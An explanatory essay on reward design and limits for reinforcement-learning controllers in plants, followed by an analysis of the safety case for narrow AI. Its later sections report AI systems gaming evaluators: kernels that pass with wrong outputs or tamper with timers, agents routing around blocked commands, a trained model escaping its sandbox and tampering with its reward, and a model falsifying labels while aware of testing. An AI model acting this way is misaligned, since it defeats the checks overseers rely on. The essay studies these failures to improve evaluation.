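Operators want a plant to run cheaply, safely and steadily for decades, and engineers must express those goals as numbers for a learned controller. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) lists five measures for a factory's heating network: operating cost, reliable supply of heat, energy efficiency, equipment wear and carbon dioxide emissions. Only operating cost is naturally measured in money, so an engineer who adds several of these measures into one reward has to choose how much each is worth.

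Luo and colleagues included only energy use in the reward for their chiller plant controller and wrote the other requirements as limits, 59 on the controller's commands and 24 on sensor readings. The building managers could easily recognize a bad situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance.

With one limit, the controller's problem is to choose a policy *π* that solves

maximize *R*(*π*) subject to *C*(*π*) ≤ *d*

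*R* is the average reward per hour, *C* is the average amount by which the plant exceeds the limit, and *d* is the largest acceptable value of *C*. This is one of four common ways to state a limit.

| Way of stating the limit | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | Each breach lowers the reward | The controller breaches the limit when that saves more than the penalty |
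| Limit on the average | The average breach must stay below a set value | A short, severe breach passes |
| Hard limit on actions | Software blocks commands outside a set range | Permitted commands still lead to a bad temperature, for example in hot weather |
| Separate safety layer | Another program monitors the plant and can return it to the old controller | The layer misses anything it does not monitor, and may act late |

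### Penalties and averages

According to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), engineers who apply reinforcement learning to process control mostly use penalties to enforce limits. If each degree-hour above a temperature limit incurs a penalty of 2 units but saves energy worth 3 units, the controller gains 1 unit and will breach the limit whenever it can. A penalty of 4 would prevent this, but if the price of electricity doubled, the same breach would save 6 and the controller would exceed the limit again.

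An engineer who finds it easier to say how much breach is acceptable can have the software find the penalty. The software maximizes

*R*(*π*) − *λ* [*C*(*π*) − *d*]

where *λ*, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty per unit of breach. After each round of training it adjusts the multiplier by the rule

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η* [*C*(*π*) − *d*])

with a small step size *η*. The penalty rises while the average breach is too large and falls when there is room to spare.

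Suppose the saving from further warming falls steadily from 3 units per degree at the limit to 2 units per degree one degree above it. With a penalty of 2 units per degree, the controller stops one degree above the limit. If the permitted average breach is 0.5 degrees and *η* is 0.5, the penalty rises from 2 to 2.25, then 2.375, and approaches 2.5. The breach shrinks from 1 degree to 0.75, then 0.625, and approaches 0.5. The final penalty equals the saving per degree from further warming at the permitted breach. The room is warmer than permitted throughout the adjustment, so this method is risky if the controller is learning on the real plant.

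A limit on the average also doesn't control how the breach is spread over time. If the average excess may be at most 0.5 degrees, a controller can exceed the limit by 12 degrees for one hour a day and still comply, because 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5. This could save money if electricity were very expensive for one hour each afternoon. Averaging the square of the excess helps, because the daily average is then 6 for the 12-degree hour and only 0.25 for a steady half-degree breach. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that process plants typically need their limits to hold at every step, both during and after training, while standard methods mainly control the average after training.

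### Filtering actions and handing back control

Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get penalty values from the people who ran the buildings, so they filtered the controller's actions instead. Every five minutes, the program generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the limits on commands. Ten neural networks predict each combination's energy use and the highest or lowest value that each constrained sensor will reach in the next 15 minutes. The program discards combinations predicted to breach a limit, with an extra margin where the networks disagree. It usually picks the remaining combination with the best predicted energy use, again allowing for disagreement. About 5% of the time, it tries a promising but less certain option to gather data.

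The limits on commands always hold, but the limits on sensor readings hold only if the predictions are right. The old controller therefore takes over if a reading breaches a limit by more than a tolerable amount, or if no combination passes the filter.

Correcting unsafe actions may work better than penalizing them. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling controller that first learned to imitate existing control and then had its unsafe actions corrected. It had far fewer thermal violations than controllers that relied on reward shaping. The comparison does not separate the effect of the correction from that of the imitation.

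A safety layer can inflate the new controller's score if evaluators leave out the hours when the old controller was running, since those are likely to be the hardest hours. Lademann and colleagues avoid this by keeping those hours in the evaluation.

### Data centers and commercial buildings

Google's data centers are the best-known deployment. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effect of possible settings and applies the best ones directly. It discards low-confidence actions, and both the cloud software and the local control system check each command against their own limits. Operators can switch back to the old control rules at any time.

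Over nine months, the reported improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30%. The baseline was the data centers' own performance before AI control, so changes in equipment or server load could account for part of the gain. Efficiency was measured as the power needed per unit of cooling, which can improve while total energy use rises. For example, if a plant goes from supplying 1,000 tons of cooling at 0.60 kilowatts per ton to supplying 1,200 tons at 0.55, its power draw rises from 600 to 660 kilowatts. This probably had little effect on Google's result, because the servers largely determine how much cooling a data center needs.

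An earlier Google system, which only recommended settings to operators, reportedly cut cooling energy use by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

The trials by Luo and colleagues had a much better comparison, because the new and old controllers ran on alternate days. Each trial lasted three months, and the savings were about 9% at a university campus and 13% at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Engineers had tuned the old controllers beforehand, so the saving over an ordinary, untuned plant might be larger. But the trials ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the system saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two field experiments rather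 than a broad, lasting rollout.

One of the controller's strategies is hard to classify. The water in a shared supply pipe had to stay at or below 45°F, but the sensor inside a chiller read 2 degrees higher than the sensor in the pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe's reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues present this as a successful correction for miscalibrated sensors. That is right if the chiller's sensor read too high, but if the pipe's sensor read too low, the water was too warm and the controller was saving energy by exploiting a faulty sensor. Luo and colleagues do not say which sensor was wrong.

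More recently, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a method in a working data center that learns from existing operating records instead of experimenting on the plant. The paper reports cooling energy savings of 14% to 21% and no violations of safety or operating limits in 2,000 hours of tests. If violations occurred independently at a constant rate, that record would still be compatible with a rate as high as about one every four weeks, at the 95% confidence level.

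### A reward for shaping plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma for nuclear fusion research. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a controller in simulation and ran it on the TCV tokamak in Switzerland, where it set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

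The reward combines many objectives, such as the plasma's current, position and shape. For each one, the program measures the distance from the target and converts it to a quality score between 0 and 1. It then combines the scores, giving extra weight to the worst. A simulation that breaks an operating limit ends early with a large negative reward. Degrave and colleagues also used rewards and early termination to keep the controller out of conditions that the simulator represents poorly, where it might have learned to exploit numerical errors.

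Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give one formula for combining the scores:

combined score = Σ *w*ᵢ *x*ᵢ exp(*αx*ᵢ) ÷ Σ *w*ᵢ exp(*αx*ᵢ)

where *x*ᵢ is the score for objective *i*, *w*ᵢ is its weight and *α* is zero or negative. Suppose two equally weighted objectives score 0.9 and 0.1. With *α* = 0, the formula gives their ordinary average of 0.5. With *α* = −5, it gives 0.11, so excellent control of the current cannot make up for a badly shaped plasma. A weighted sum, by contrast, lets a controller sacrifice one objective for another, as in the penalty example.

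On TCV, the controller kept the plasma's current within 0.62 kiloamperes of its target and the plasma's edge within 0.75 centimeters, on average, over about 0.9 seconds. The researchers had considered errors of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimeters reasonable. The power supplies could get stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction, so the researchers added a term that discouraged coil currents near zero. The controller then learned to use higher voltages to reverse the current.

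The controller determined anything that the reward did not specify. When Degrave and colleagues asked it only to hold the plasma's position and current, it sensibly made the plasma rounder, which removed an instability. But elongated plasmas hold heat better, so a researcher who wanted one and did not specify it would have got the wrong shape.

A stricter reward can make a controller more or less accurate. In plasma-control simulations by Tracey and colleagues, a narrower tolerance for shape errors cut the average error on a simple task from 0.57 to 0.20 centimeters. On a harder task, tightening the tolerance for one feature of the plasma from the start of training raised the shape error from 1.1 to 4.5 centimeters, because the controller rarely earned enough reward to learn from. Training first with the looser reward and then with the stricter one cut the error in that feature by 57%.

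### Chemical and gas plants

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, has used reinforcement learning to run a distillation column at a chemical plant. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from liquids with similar boiling points. Operators had adjusted two of its valves by hand because conventional controllers could not compensate for changes in the weather. The AI had to keep the liquid level steady and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible.

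Yokogawa (2022) describes how the engineers trained the AI on a simulator, tested it against past and live data, and asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its instructions. The AI then controlled the valves for 35 days in early 2022, with the plant's existing safety systems still in place. It resumed after a maintenance shutdown and had run for almost a year when Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant had formally adopted it. The company reports that the products met their specifications and that steam use fell by 40% compared with manual control, but does not say in the announcement whether this figure is adjusted for changes in weather or production.

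The technology has since spread to a much larger site. In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several AI agents were controlling the removal of acidic gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity. A detailed evaluation was still under way, and the announcement does not describe the baseline.

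### A heating network where researchers measured wear

The 2026 study by Lademann and colleagues is the most useful for judging an objective because it reports wear as well as cost. The network in the study belongs to a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt and has a boiler, heat storage and two gas-fired units that produce both heat and electricity. Frequent starts wear these units out, and the manufacturer specifies an average run of at least three hours.

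The reward is a weighted sum of operating costs and penalties for temperature errors, starts and short runs. The software also blocks the controller from stopping a heat-and-power unit until the unit has run for three hours. The researchers compared the trained controller with the factory's existing rules over 90 simulated days and three real days.

| Measure | Rules, simulated | AI, simulated | Rules, real | AI, real |
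|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Average run (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |

In simulation, the AI cut costs by 18% and respected the three-hour minimum, but its average run was 72% shorter than under the old rules, which means about 3.5 times as many starts for the same hours of operation. The old rules had been much gentler on the equipment than the limit required, and the AI used up most of that margin. An engineer who checked only whether the controller met the limit would have missed the change.

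On the real network, the AI controller did worse than the rule-based one on all four measures. Its total reward was also much lower (−297 against −95), so the reward ranked the two correctly, although the tests began from different conditions. The simulator was probably the main problem. It had predicted total gas and electricity use to within 5% or 6% over two days, but the AI's advantage in simulation did not carry over to the real network. Three days is also too short to judge wear, since a unit that runs for 11 hours at a time can complete only about six runs.

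The AI also kept the heat storage constantly active and often switched it between charging and discharging. The average run length of the heat-and-power units would not reflect any wear this caused to valves and pumps.

### What the other objectives left out

The other deployments provide little or no evidence about wear.

| System | How it handled comfort, quality or wear | What the developers reported |
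|---|---|---|
| Google's data centers | Safety limits set by operators | Cooling efficiency, but no figures for wear or maintenance |
| Commercial buildings | Limits on temperatures and on how often chillers start | How often sensor readings met their limits, but not wear |
| TCV tokamak | Operating limits and a term for stuck power supplies | Accuracy in experiments lasting a second or two |
| Distillation column | Product specifications and a target liquid level | Product quality, but not valve wear |

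Luo and colleagues allowed chillers to turn on or off at most once every two hours. They left the order in which the chillers ran to the old system, because balancing the chillers' workloads takes weeks and their model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Both precautions were sensible, but a two-hour limit can hide the same loss of margin as the three-hour limit in Darmstadt. They inferred from the sensor limits that comfort was unchanged, and reported no survey of the occupants. The reward covered only the chiller plant's energy, but warmer chilled water can make fans elsewhere in the building work harder, which would offset part of the saving.

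Researchers may measure a breach of an operating limit and still judge it acceptable. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) compares a learned controller with the existing rules for running chillers at an Australian university. The controller supplied 8.81 units of cooling per unit of electricity, compared with 8.03 under the rules, but it ran chillers below their minimum load more often than the rules did. According to the paper, these breaches were brief and occurred when little cooling was needed. The paper still describes the controller's overall compliance with limits as superior, because the controller followed the cooling load more accurately.

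### Why published cases of gaming are rare

None of these sources reports a clear case of a deployed controller that gamed its objective. The ambiguous sensor in the cooling trial comes closest. Tight limits are probably part of the reason there are no clear cases. Google restricted its system to a narrow range of conditions and accepted smaller savings. The filter in the commercial buildings also favored settings for which the networks made similar predictions, which kept the search away from the unfamiliar conditions where predictions are worst.

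Operators also intervene early. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that during the 35-day test of the distillation column, some operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Luo and colleagues regularly compared their controller's decisions with those of the old one and adjusted the limits with the equipment supplier. Most of the adjustments they describe loosened limits that conflicted or were too strict, which suggests that excessive caution was a more common problem than gaming. But if an operator stops a strange strategy and an engineer adds a limit against it, the episode may never appear in a paper.

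Selective reporting is harder to rule out. Most of the favorable results come from companies that built or sell the controllers, and a plant owner has little reason to publicize a failure. The clearly unfavorable result comes from a university group studying why such controllers struggle in practice. This pattern suggests selective reporting, but with so few deployments it could also reflect differences in the teams' skill or in the plants.

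Some harm would also take longer to appear than these tests lasted. A compressor that wears out in 12 years instead of 20 would look normal in a three-month trial. Detecting the difference would take years of maintenance records from similar plants under the old and new controllers. Logs of overrides, returns to the old controller and changes to the limits would be quicker to collect and would show how often people had to correct the AI.

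## Whether these failures weaken the safety case for narrow AI

The plant controllers could do only a few things, such as change a temperature setting or start a chiller. Advocates of narrow AI see such restrictions as a reason to prefer it to general-purpose agents. Their reasoning can serve as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument should apply to chip placers, compiler optimizers and cooling controllers, so their failures are a fair test of it.

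### The argument and its premises

The safety case for narrow AI has three premises: a narrow system can act only within its domain, engineers can measure whether it achieves its goal, and they can check its output before anyone uses it. If all three hold, the system's failures should stay contained.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposes that highly capable AI should take the form of many services, each performing tasks for people, instead of one agent with its own goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler supports the premise about domains by arguing that restricting a system's resources and information at its boundaries limits what it can do. He supports the premise about goals by arguing that people can describe and limit the objectives of bounded tasks.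 He grants that AI systems for engineering design match the classic template for a risky agent, but answers that design work divides into smaller tasks that do not need an agent, and that human oversight adds value to the work.

Aguirre (2023) argues that humanity should not build AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than people. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay from Keep The Future Human, recommends "Tool AI" instead. It lists systems that are "capable but narrow and very controllable", such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, among the least problematic. It also recommends that people stay closely involved in what a system does and keep the important decisions. The chapter compares tools to a chainsaw, which can hurt its user but is not inherently unsafe in the way a pet tiger is.

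*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a general rather than narrow tool, a "Scientist AI" that would know a great deal but have no goals of its own. To keep goals from emerging, developers would train it on a fixed objective that does not depend on its interactions with the world, or would let people ask it only about hypothetical situations. A system trained this way should have little incentive to tamper with a test program. But the surrogate models that overrated wings and robot bodies had no goals either, and a separate search program exploited their errors. If an engineer used a Scientist AI's predictions to score thousands of designs, a search program could exploit its errors too.

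### Cheap mistakes that people soon caught

An advocate can argue that the failures went as the safety case predicts. Outside users found the fault in the AI CUDA Engineer within days, and the harm to the company was some embarrassment and wasted work. A physically impossible result, such as the 374-fold ReLU speedup, is easy to distrust. Google's engineers compared finished metrics before they adopted an AI layout, so a misleading proxy would waste computing time but would not put a bad layout into a processor. In the DR. KERNEL experiments, the exploit that the check could detect became rarer once it stopped earning a reward. None of these systems resisted correction, the failure people fear most from a general agent. Drexler also writes that services bring "ample risks", so he did not promise that they would be faultless.

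This is convincing about the amount of harm. None of the kernel, chip or simulator studies reports an injury or a damaged plant.

The argument is less convincing about how visible the failures are. Researchers considered a faulty softmax kernel with a modest false speedup their best result for two days. KernelBench's slow baseline was still in use in 2026, more than a year after the benchmark appeared. Quick correction also depended on Sakana releasing its kernels.

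### The burden on the evaluator

A critic can argue that the failures refute the premise about measurable goals in the field where it should be easiest to satisfy. Speed is one of the easiest goals to measure, yet evaluators accepted kernels that computed almost nothing. In several chip placement studies, the quick estimates had little relation to final timing. If so, a score alone does not make narrow AI safe. The safety case must also show that the evaluator is reliable, and the evaluator is often a program with no safety case of its own.

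The seriousness of these failures depends on how long a better check takes and what happens if a bad design passes. An incorrect kernel wastes an afternoon if someone retests it. Robert Feldt's simulated aircraft brakes earned a perfect score with a force that could have killed the pilot on a real carrier. Operators of a cooling plant might not learn for years that a controller had worn out the compressors.

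Search also makes a false pass much more likely than the evaluator's error rate suggests. Suppose one design in 1,000 has a dangerous defect that raises its score above that of every sound design, and the final safety check misses 1% of these defects. A design picked at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being defective and passing. But a search through 10,000 designs will find about ten defective ones and rank them at the top. If the engineer checks the designs in order of score and accepts the first that passes, the chance of accepting a defective one is about 10%.

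That calculation assumes the check misses defects at random. If it always misses one type of defect, the engineer will almost certainly accept the top-scoring design with that defect. For example, KernelBench's tolerance let all-zero softmax outputs pass.

The problem may be worse for goals that no program can check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that seem to barely try on such tasks, mainly conceptual work and writing. This is one researcher's impression of language models, not a measurement. But engineering also has goals like this, such as a design that other people can maintain, and a code-writing agent with the same habit could neglect them.

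Still, the failures refute the premise only if it means that the score inside the search loop is the goal. Drexler does not require that, since he argues that a system can stay focused on its task without a formal specification. Engineers can also measure the figure of merit for a few final designs by running the complete chip flow, refining the simulation grid or timing the whole application. The premise then holds for those designs, though the check is slower. It fails for goals such as durability, which take years to measure even for a few designs.

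### General models in narrow jobs

Another defense is that many of the recent cases are weak evidence about narrow AI because general language models produced them. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI models that reasoned during training about how to pass a test without doing the task. It also describes agents that tried other commands after developers had blocked the obvious ones. These exploits draw on general knowledge. OpenAI's o3, for example, could make Python load a different copy of NumPy because it knew how Python finds its libraries. A program trained only on circuit layouts has no such knowledge, so on this view the cases are a reason to prefer narrow systems.

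A program can get a false score without the general knowledge that deliberate tampering requires. Karl Sims's swimming creatures, the checkerboard structures and the overrated robots in Design-Bench all came from programs that had no information beyond their task.

The defense also depends on what counts as narrow. Drexler wrote in 2019, before it was common to build specialized tools on large general models. AlphaEvolve, Magellan and AutoPass all do narrow jobs, but in each a general language model writes the code or chooses the changes. An engineer who installs a "compiler optimizer" may therefore be running a general agent with narrow instructions. Advocates can make the safety case sounder by excluding such systems, but it then no longer covers much of the newest engineering software.

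### What a placer and a code-writing agent can reach

A system's ability to act outside its domain depends more on its interface than on its task. AlphaChip outputs a list of block positions, so however long it trains, it can exploit only evaluator faults that some arrangement of blocks triggers. It cannot change the congestion formula or read the answer from memory.

A language model that writes GPU kernels also has a narrow task, but its output is a program. If the evaluator runs that program in its own process, the program may be able to read output left in memory by the reference implementation, replace the timing functions, or do work that the timer does not measure.

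| System | What it outputs | How it could get a false or misleading score | Time needed for a better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip placer | Positions of blocks | Layouts that the estimates overrate | Hours |
| Compiler-pass selector | A list of existing passes | Sequences that suit the instruction count or the test input | Seconds to minutes |
| Plant controller | Settings within limits | Settings that suit a faulty sensor or neglect an unstated goal | Months or years for wear |
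| Kernel-writing agent in the evaluator's process | Any code that the process may run | Wrong outputs that pass, and interference with the timer, the memory or the reference | Minutes to hours |

In the Berkeley experiment on copying data between cloud providers, the exploit appeared when the researchers let the model edit the whole file. This is one observation, but it fits Drexler's argument about boundaries.

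Engineers can narrow the interface again by running the kernel in a separate process that has no access to the reference or the clock. The evaluator sends inputs to that process and compares the outputs with the reference outside it. This would stop the kernel from interfering with the measurement, but it would not have caught the ReLU kernel, which passed because the test data was too narrow. Evaluating a code-writing agent therefore requires both isolation and better test inputs.

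A plant controller's commands are as limited as a placer's, but they take effect within minutes, before anyone can measure their long-term results. Engineers can run the full design flow on a chip layout before using it. Measuring the long-term results of a chiller setting would take a year of maintenance records, so the check before use covers only the limits and the predictions. The setting can also affect equipment outside the controller's domain, such as fans elsewhere in the building.

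### Whether gaming spreads beyond the task

If a system that learns to game one score goes on to behave badly elsewhere, the failure is not contained. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, where Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a large language model on 80 of the company's environments that they knew to be hackable, without the usual effort to prevent hacking. The model learned to hack them. In later simulated tests, it broke out of its sandbox (the restricted environment it was supposed to stay in), attacked other systems to obtain an answer key and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The version from before this training never carried out such attacks.

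The spread was limited, and the model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader or offered no high reward for misbehaving. The researchers also found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research. This limit helps little in engineering optimization, though, because an optimization loop always has a grader.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for the motive behind such behavior. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader preferred one thing and another authority, such as its users, preferred something else. Later versions leaned more toward what the grader preferred. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), limits this result to the coding environments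 it tested. The researchers chose coding partly because they expected the effect to be strongest there.

An engineer cannot assume that a result for one language model applies to another. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes tests on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Getting models to learn hacking through reinforcement learning was harder than the researchers expected. When they trained models directly on examples of hacking, the behavior spread across coding problems much more readily in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models than in Alibaba's Qwen 3 models.

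### Why the variety of training may matter

A trait can spread in training even if nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level after one round of selection is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄*

where *z* is the level of the trait in an answer, *w* is the weight that selection gives the answer and *w̄* is the average weight. Suppose 10% of a model's answers have a certain trait, and those answers succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round favors answers in proportion to their success, the trait's share rises to 11.8% after one round and 41% after ten. The trait may have nothing to do with the task, as long as it tends to occur in answers that succeed. Soubki and colleagues tested their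 version on language models, and its estimates closely tracked the measured changes.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is such a strategy, because a model that infers what the grader rewards can use the same approach on every task.

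*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, uses a toy model to reach a similar hypothesis. Each attempt at a task involves either reasoning about the reward or skills specific to that task. Whichever succeeds more often becomes more common, and both improve with practice. Suppose reasoning about the reward starts out in one attempt in 1,000. Before the task's own skills catch up, training on a task multiplies the odds of such reasoning by 7 on that task and by 1.5 on every other task. With one task, it ends up in 0.7% of attempts. With ten tasks it ends up in 21%, and with 20 tasks in 94%.

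These numbers are invented, and the outcome depends on them. If the reasoning did not carry over between tasks, its share would stay at 0.7% however many tasks there were. By the post's own account, the model makes several unrealistic assumptions, such as that practice at a task without reward-seeking does not improve reward-seeking. In the model, reward-seeking can also win on a single task if it starts with a large enough advantage or improves much faster than task-specific skills. Narrow training therefore lowers the risk in this model but does not remove it.

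The evidence is reassuring for a placer trained from scratch on circuit layouts. Its training data contain nothing about graders, so training has no reasoning about graders to amplify. The traits that training can reinforce incidentally are layout patterns, such as packing memories tightly, and at worst they produce a bad layout of another circuit.

A language model fine-tuned to write kernels is a less certain case. Kevin and CUDA-L1 both learned exploits during training, and their developers reported results only on kernels. The final stage of training was narrow, but the models already knew about tests and graders from earlier training, so the Anthropic result is more worrying for them than for a placer. However, Anthropic used 80 environments, and the theory predicts less spread from a single kind of task. An experiment could settle this by training one model only on hackable kernel tasks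 and another on a mixture, with equal compute, and then testing both on unrelated work.

Narrow systems can still learn the wrong goal. Højmark and colleagues recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study this problem in agents trained on one or more tasks in sequence. Using more than 100 training sequences and over 250 unfamiliar environments, they report that agents often show unintended goal-directed behavior in environments they weren't trained on. A placer trained only on circuits whose memories belong at the edge might put memories at the edge of every circuit. That failure would stay within chip design, but a test on circuits like the training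 examples would miss it.

### What a safety case would have to add

The safety case needs to describe the system as well as its task. For a code-writing agent, that means stating which files it can change, what its programs can read, and whether the evaluator runs in a separate process. Proofs could support some of these statements. Keep The Future Human recommends proving properties such as a person's ability to shut a system down, and says such proofs are now possible for quite short programs. A proof of memory safety, such as ProofWright's, rules out writing to memory that does not belong to the kernel, but it would not cover the Python code around the kernel, where a program can also interfere with the timer.

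The case also needs an error rate for the evaluator. *Engineering the future* asks for "a number characterizing the probability of something happening" and a reason to believe it. If *n* independent tests reveal no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*, so a claim of less than one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 tests. Running 3,000 kernel checks at one minute each takes 50 hours, while 3,000 full chip flows at 3.7 hours each would take a single machine 15 months.

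Those tests have to use designs selected by a search, because ordinary designs rarely trigger the faults a search finds. Engineers should also submit candidates with known defects, as Veit's kernel contracts require, and record how many the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator rejects all 300 randomly chosen defective candidates, its miss rate for defects of that kind is probably below 1%. This test can't measure the miss rate for exploits nobody has thought of, so the safety case should also state how much search the optimizer may do before someone reviews the evaluator again.

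A plant's safety case should list everything that must not get worse and compare the AI's results on each item with the old controller's actual performance. In the Darmstadt heating network, that comparison would have shown that the AI's simulated runs were much shorter than the old controller's, even though they met the three-hour minimum. Slow harm such as wear needs monitoring for years after approval, with a stated level of harm at which operators return to the old controller.

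Behavioral tests are weaker evidence for an optimizer that contains a general language model than for a placer, because the model may recognize that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in only 0.17% of test runs but voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because of this awareness and because testing lasted only three days. The engineer should therefore treat the model's code as untrusted and rely on isolation and independent checks. The engineer should also repeat the tests whenever the supplier replaces the model, because models differ in how readily gaming spreads.
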